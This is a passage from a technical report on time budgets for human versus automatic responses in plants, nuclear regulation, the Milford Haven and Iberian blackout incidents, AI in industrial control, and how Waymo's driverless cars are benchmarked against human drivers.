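At 4 °C a minute, the compressor would reach its limit after 10 minutes, before the operator had finished the diagnosis. The actual simulations were closer to this case. For the compressor and two other faults, Akintoye and Harrow found that the time budget was well below 20 to 30 minutes, so none of the three alarms could count as a layer of protection. The plant needs an automatic trip for each fault.

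A trip also leaves the operator less time to avoid a shutdown. If the compressor trips at 110 °C, the operator has 30 minutes at the slower rate instead of 40. Lowering the alarm setting to 70 °C would restore the lost 10 minutes, but the alarm would be only 8 °C above the normal temperature and would sound more often for harmless changes.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear power

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems at nuclear plants to start automatically for faults that need a response within about 30 minutes, according to its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The systems should also have enough capacity, such as cooling water, to run for that long without help.

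A power reactor is complex and can fail in many ways, so operators may need a long time to work out what is wrong. The operator of a simpler nuclear facility can argue for a different limit. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone first has to get to the equipment.

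Regulators differ on when to start counting the time a plant must protect itself. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that starts the fault, whereas ONR's 2024 guidance counts from when the operator is made aware of it. If the instruments take 5 minutes to reveal a leak, the first method requires the plant to protect itself for only 25 minutes after the alarm, rather than 30. A 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* also counts from the fault.

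Operators can still act during the half hour. ONR wants them to be able to start safety systems themselves, but not to cancel a correct automatic action. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, pumps automatically began injecting cooling water into the reactor. Operators misread the instruments, thought there was too much water, and cut back the flow within minutes, and part of the core melted.

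The 30-minute figure is a cautious design assumption and doesn't show that a crew will succeed once 30 minutes have passed. ONR also expects an analysis of each task and evidence that people can do it reliably. If the plant depends on the crew acting within the first 30 minutes, the Western European regulators want a clear written procedure that crews regularly practise in a full simulator.

### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

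Early on 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent the morning trying to keep one unit running. The outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and overflowed into the flare system, the pipes that carry waste gas away to be burned. At 1:23 p.m., about five hours after the storm, a pipe in that system broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people.

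The official inquiry counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 s, with two operators to deal with them. Even if the operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about 5 s to read an alarm, understand it and act.

The flood of alarms made a last-minute recovery very unlikely, but the operators had been in trouble for hours by then. Even ten times the 30 minutes that designers allow for responding to a safety alarm was not enough. Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have revealed the problem, but HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the control room's displays gave no proper overview of the process. It also lists poor maintenance, unassessed changes to the plant, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

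People had time to decide whether to shut the unit down. Managers could have made that decision easier by setting a rule in advance, for instance that operators shut down any unit whose liquid they can't account for within half an hour.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Under EEMUA 191, an average of one alarm every 10 minutes per operator is acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute is unacceptable. Up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset should be manageable. With more than 100 in that time, operators are likely to stop using the alarm system, and at Milford Haven there were about 250 in 10 minutes.

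These figures are benchmarks with no legal force. According to slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, IChemE (2021), EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements, so no company can claim to comply with it. The international standard IEC 62682 does contain requirements. It defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a message that requires no action shouldn't sound as an alarm.

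A plant's average alarm rate can hide short periods when operators get more alarms than they can handle. An average of one alarm every 10 minutes comes to 144 a day, but if 100 of those arrive during a single 10-minute upset, operators would be overwhelmed when they most needed the alarms. An assessor should ask for the number of alarms in the busiest 10 minutes of the past year as well as the average.

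A designer can reduce alarm floods by hiding alarms that follow automatically from another event. When a pump trips, the operator needs to know about the pump but doesn't need a separate low-flow alarm from every pipe it feeds. Hiding those alarms could also hide a leak in one of the pipes, so they should stay available in a list. Assigning priorities also helps if few alarms get the highest priority. A common target is about 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low.

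### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because rising voltage was part of the cascade.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

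In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two periods of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth between regions. Operators responded by reducing Spain's exports to France, connecting more lines within Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France was controlled. These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because the lines were carrying less power. The times and amounts in the table come from the panel's factual report, published in October 2025.

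| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First period of oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second period of oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and small wind and solar plants disconnect over the next minute |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | About 730 MW of solar generation trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | About 930 MW of wind and solar generation trips in several provinces |
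| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems disconnect customers |
| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines between Spain and France |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapse |

Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* counts its 90 seconds from about when the voltage began to rise. The collapse came only 27 s after the Granada trip and 8 s after the Badajoz trips. An operator who took half a minute to understand the first large trip would have been too late to act.

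The cascade was self-reinforcing because many wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When they reduced their output quickly or disconnected, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose and more plants tripped.

### Which automatic actions helped

Overvoltage protection disconnects a generator before high voltage damages it. In the Iberian blackout, each disconnection in Spain also raised the voltage for the generators that remained. Some small solar installations were especially sensitive to high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says it tripped many of their inverters, which convert solar power for the grid. ENTSO-E's report found that such installations can be exposed to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits.

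The falling frequency showed a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers was the right response to that shortage. But it also took load off lines whose voltage was already too high, which tends to raise the voltage further. This protection suits a grid that has lost generation but is otherwise healthy, and it could not stop a collapse driven by voltage.

The relays on the French border did limit the damage by separating the failing grid from its neighbour. ENTSO-E reports only brief disruption in a small area of south-west France and no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

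People then had to restart the grid, a process slow enough for them to direct. They restored Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

### Supervising settings, reserves and margins

People could not have supervised the trips one at a time, but they had chosen the settings that caused them. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, whereas the usual limit in continental Europe is 420 kV. Suppose generators start to trip at 440 kV and the voltage is rising by 1 kV per second. A grid that starts at 435 kV has 5 s before the first trip, and one that starts at 420 kV has 20 s. Neither gives an operator enough time, but 20 s gives automatic voltage control a much better chance of stopping the rise.

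Reserves also have to match the type of danger. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 MW of fast reserve for a sudden loss of generation. The large trips before 12:33:18 came to about 2,000 MW, so the loss of power alone should not have brought down the grid. But Spain did not have enough equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly.

The operators' actions before the blackout show why they need to see several margins together. Damping the oscillations was reasonable, but it used up some of the voltage margin. A control room could show how close each region is to its voltage limit and estimate how a planned switching action would change that. Operators would then have minutes to compare their options, which a person can realistically do.

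ENTSO-E's panel recommended stronger operating practices, better monitoring, and closer coordination and data exchange between the companies involved. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them linked directly to the causes of the blackout. They cover voltage control, oscillations, how generators disconnect, and the grid's defences and restart. The panel considers the necessary technology ready to use.

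Better measurements are among the most useful of these changes. According to Digital Substation, the grid had too few devices that take precisely synchronised readings for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations. It says the report calls for more of these devices, automatic detection of oscillations, and tests of whether power stations can restart without outside power. The tests would happen every three years, or after significant changes to voltage controls or protection.

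An assessor of a grid or plant should ask for a list of its protection settings, the reason for each one and who may change it, then check the settings in the equipment against the list. Someone else, such as the maker of thousands of rooftop inverters, may control some of the most important settings. After every disturbance, engineers should look for equipment that tripped too early or too late, even if nothing serious followed, because a small disturbance can reveal a bad setting before a large one does.

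### AI in industrial control

Companies are starting to add AI to these control systems. On 3 December 2025, the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in several countries, led by CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia (NSA, 2025). *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* covers the systems that run plants, water supplies and power grids.

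The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it can be unreliable and invent information. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, both for safety and because AI may be too slow for some control tasks.

An engineer can review AI's maintenance advice through the normal process for approving changes, but nobody can approve each move of a valve that AI adjusts every second. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, trouble can escalate before operators notice. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to bring in a person. For a fast process, the threshold should also trigger an automatic return to ordinary control.

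False alarms from AI could recreate the overload at Milford Haven. If an AI system checks 500 pumps and motors once an hour and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks, it produces 5 false alarms an hour. That is nearly all of the 6 alarms an hour acceptable for one operator under EEMUA 191. If one machine a week develops a real fault, the operator gets 840 false alarms for each real one. The agencies advise companies to compare false alarms with real faults in this way. A maintenance warning that can wait until morning should go into a report instead of the alarm system.

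The agencies also worry that operators will lose the skill to run a plant without AI, much as Bainbridge argued about earlier automation. They recommend that operators keep practicing manual skills and that staff learn to check AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or a machine's vibration. They want the plant to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. A company should test that fallback with the operators who are on shift, and should keep the automatic trips separate from the AI.

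## Judging performance against a human driver

A pressure trip in a refinery works if it acts before the vessel reaches its design limit. Nobody has set a comparable limit for how well a driverless car must drive, so companies and regulators compare its driving with a person's.

An engineer can put a human reference model, which simulates how a competent driver would respond, into the same conflict as the automated car and see which does better. This comparison tests only the response after danger appears. Simulating past crashes with the automated car in place of one driver shows whether it would have avoided them, but not whether it would cause new ones. Crash rates on public roads reflect errors that nobody thought to simulate, but they take millions of miles of driving to collect and can't show why rates differ.

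### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, models a careful driver with fixed numbers. When a car in the next lane starts to cut in, the model driver perceives a risk once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, assesses the risk for 0.4 s and takes another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to about 7.6 m/s². The times come from Japanese research and practice, and the braking values from Japanese and American experiments.

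Under the regulation, the automated car should avoid any collision that a model human driver could have avoided. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, this driver needs about 17 m to avoid contact.

An inspector can check these numbers with a calculator, but real drivers don't take the same time to respond in every situation. The regulation also contains a second model, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which brakes gently when a conflict first looks possible and harder as the risk grows. The second model is more cautious, but both respond only to what nearby vehicles are doing and weren't designed to slow down for a school.

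### How NIEON and ReD respond

Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Engström and colleagues at Waymo (2022) based the model's response time on how quickly surprising evidence builds up. The model responds later to a car that drifts across the road than to one that swerves, because a swerve gives clear evidence almost at once and a drift gives it gradually. The researchers fitted the model to crashes and near misses recorded in ordinary cars during a large US study.

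NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond. In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which also selects how to respond and can revise that choice. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology.

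The simulated driver has to judge another car's distance and speed from the angle it fills in the driver's view and how fast that angle grows. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the angle grows at roughly

wv/d²

At the same closing speed, the apparent size of a car ahead grows only a quarter as fast at 50 m as at 25 m. The simulated driver cannot detect growth below a set rate, so it responds late when a distant car brakes.

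The simulated driver then predicts a range of paths for the other car, favouring those that obey traffic rules. If its own plan now looks likely to end badly, surprise rises and adds to the evidence for changing the plan:

new evidence = old evidence + gain × surprise

Once the evidence reaches a threshold, the simulated driver compares a limited number of new plans. It picks the one that best balances avoiding a collision against keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not braking or steering harshly. If the danger remains, evidence builds up again and the driver makes another choice.

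In one simulated run, the driver follows 1.5 s behind another car at 54 km/h. The car ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 s to notice, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough evidence and 0.2 s to move its foot, so its car starts to slow after 1.4 s.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match published data on braking behind another car and results from a British simulator study in which an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, against a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned into the driver's path at a junction. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the participants'.

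When the researchers removed the expectation that others obey the rules, the simulated driver responded sooner at the junction and avoided nearly every collision. So part of a human driver's delay there may come from trusting the other driver to give way. But without that expectation, the model was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic.

Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but the data came from ordinary participants, and the model reproduces their failures. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, ReD crashed in 82% of runs, and most participants crashed too. All three scenarios involved only one other vehicle, so they are weak evidence of how well ReD predicts a person's response to a child.

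### Sixteen reconstructed crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's system with NIEON in simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, another road user did something sudden and the simulated car had to respond.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
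| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The injury figures show a clearer difference than the number of collisions. Waymo's system left 7% of the original injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON. Waymo's lead in collisions prevented comes from only two cases, and if neither driver were better overall, both cases would favour Waymo by chance one time in four.

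NIEON is a demanding benchmark because it models a driver who is always attentive, and no real person is. The choice of crashes limits what the result can show. Scanlon and colleagues left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. They could compare responses only when the simulated Waymo car entered the conflict, so the 16 cases exclude any that it avoided earlier by driving more cautiously.

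Waymo did all of this research on its own system. The test would be stronger if an outside laboratory chose the crashes and ran both drivers through them, without telling Waymo in advance which crashes it would use.

### What is known about Santa Monica

The collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 involved the kind of sudden conflict these models are meant for. Waymo says that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl who ran out between stopped cars, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has so far confirmed only that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked.

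Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Waymo's report to the regulator, lists a speed of 6 mph. This fits Waymo's public statement but doesn't independently confirm it, since the company supplied both.

Waymo attributes the figure for a human driver to its "peer-reviewed model" but doesn't name the model. It was probably NIEON, the company's established model for this purpose. Peer review of a model doesn't verify the inputs for a particular crash, such as when the girl first became visible.

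The claimed difference corresponds to a braking delay of about 0.3 s. A car braking at an assumed 7 m/s² from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) travels 3.6 m while slowing to 6 mph, but only 1.3 m while slowing to 14 mph. At that braking rate, the modelled human must have started braking 2.3 m later, a distance the car covers in 0.3 s at 17 mph. If the modelled human also braked less hard, the difference in response time was even smaller.

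Those 0.3 s matter to the person in front of the car because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

The comparison also assumes that the human driver responds quickly. If Waymo's car took 0.3 s to start braking, the modelled human took about 0.6 s. A driver who took 1.5 s, which is typical of surprised drivers, would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph.

### Whether a careful driver would have slowed down

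Scanlon and colleagues state that the NIEON model driver "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated car. In Santa Monica, it would therefore have approached at 17 mph, even if a careful person might have driven more slowly. An automated car that approached far too fast could still outperform the model driver, because the model driver would approach at the same speed.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman argues that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted beforehand to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

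Waymo's figures allow a rough test of his argument. In the next table, the automated car responds in 0.3 s and the attentive human in 0.6 s. Both brake at 7 m/s², and the girl emerges 5.9 m ahead, the distance that reproduces Waymo's two impact speeds.

| Approach speed | Automated car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short | Hits at 10 mph |
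| 12 mph | Stops 2.2 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |

Waymo has not published the car's response time, but for any value from 0.1 to 0.5 s, a human driver could have stopped in time from somewhere between 12 and 14 mph. A person who had slowed by about 5 mph would have avoided the collision despite responding more slowly than the car. The car could also have avoided it by approaching at 15 mph.

These results depend on Waymo's unverified impact speeds and on the assumption that the girl keeps to the same path. They support Koopman's view that speed mattered, but not his claim about what a careful driver would have done.

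A human driver might well have been going faster than the Waymo car. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. Measuring traffic speeds on the street outside the school at drop-off time would show how fast people usually drive there. A regulator would still have to decide whether to compare the car with a typical driver or a more careful one.

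The 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* inferred that the car had probably been over the limit moments earlier, but the NTSB has not made that finding. The car may instead have sped up after leaving the zone. It could have left at 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s². It would then have been within the law but speeding up beside a queue of cars outside a school.

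Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. That may affect who was at fault, but a careful driver allows for children crossing in the wrong place. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the time of day and the children nearby. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

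### Waymo's answer on anticipation

Waymo's researchers treat avoiding a conflict and responding to one as separate abilities. NIEON copies the automated car's approach so that a test measures only the response. This is a sensible way to test braking, but because it leaves out conflict avoidance, it can't support a general claim that the car drove better than a careful person. In its statement on Santa Monica, Waymo called the lower impact speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system but didn't mention this limit.

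The company says ReD can model "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. The model has a way to represent this, because it can favour actions that reveal more about an uncertain situation. Schumann and colleagues found that this feature affected the model's behaviour in simulations with a limited view, but removing it made almost no difference in the three scenarios they compared with human data.

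ReD's ability to anticipate is therefore plausible, but those comparisons don't show that it slows for a school as much as a careful person would. Waymo's announcement gives no ReD result for Santa Monica. A useful test would start the simulation at the stop sign outside the school, before the girl got out of the car, and let ReD set the speed. Waymo should first check those speeds against recordings of careful drivers passing schools at drop-off time.

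Waymo has made ReD's research code available for non-commercial use, so academic researchers could try this themselves. They would still need Waymo's recordings to recreate the street accurately.

### Crash rates on the road

Road crash rates reflect anticipation as well as response, because a crash that a car avoids by slowing down early is not counted. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance, using police records for ordinary streets and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

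| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The first two rows of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

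Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74%, but the estimated number avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Waymo nevertheless called its data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury.

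Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal. They read companies' descriptions of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoids comparing a scraped bumper on a robotaxi with the more serious crashes in police records. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed, from all companies, were clearly or possibly serious enough to report.

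From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Teoh and colleagues' findings support Waymo's claims more strongly than the company's own figures do, although the researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and judge severity from short, partly redacted descriptions. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but its mileage there was small.

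The study is much less informative about pedestrians. It included only one crash between a driverless Waymo and a pedestrian, so the confidence interval for the crash rate runs from 97% lower to 69% higher than the human rate. Waymo's larger data set gives a clearer result, but no independent study of similar size has confirmed it.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. At the human rate, we would expect about one in 50 million miles, so there was roughly a one in three chance of seeing none even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

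Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, which leaves fewer people to injure. This is a benefit in each crash, but it makes injury rates a poor measure of driving skill. The benefit could be offset if empty robotaxis add traffic.

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That group is suitable for estimating how robotaxis change road safety today, but not for deciding whether robotaxis drive as well as a careful person. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for drivers like NIEON because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive. Its comparison also doesn't match robotaxi and human driving by time of day, which affects crash risk.

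Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. We can learn little from the results about rural roads, snow or another company's cars. Crash rates also exclude dangerous behaviour that ends harmlessly, such as passing the school bus in Austin.

### How much a fast response contributes

The difference in crash rates can't be credited to fast response alone. Some human drivers crash because they are drunk, looking at a phone or racing, and these causes don't apply to Waymo's driving system. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, which accounts for nearly half of the total reduction in injury crashes. Braking sooner could prevent such crashes, but so could stopping at red lights or approaching junctions more slowly, and the totals don't distinguish between these.

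There were 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. Many such crashes happen because a driver is going too fast or has stopped paying attention, so a car can prevent them without responding quickly to a sudden hazard.

The reconstructed crashes allow a rough estimate of how much of the system's benefit comes from responding better than an attentive person, because the model driver, NIEON, is never impaired or inattentive. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. The difference is 9 percentage points, about a tenth of the system's reduction. It includes the effect of better choices between braking and steering as well as faster ones, and it is based on only 16 cases.

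An ordinary driver's response time includes any time spent looking elsewhere. Treating the machine's constant attention as part of its faster response would therefore attribute more of its advantage to speed. When Waymo compared its car in Santa Monica with a driver who was already attentive, the car's remaining response-time advantage was about 0.3 s.

Waymo could measure the value of the car's faster response more directly by rerunning its simulations with that response delayed by 0.3 s and everything else unchanged, then counting the extra collisions. Repeating the delayed runs at a lower approach speed would show how many of those collisions the car could avoid by slowing down earlier.
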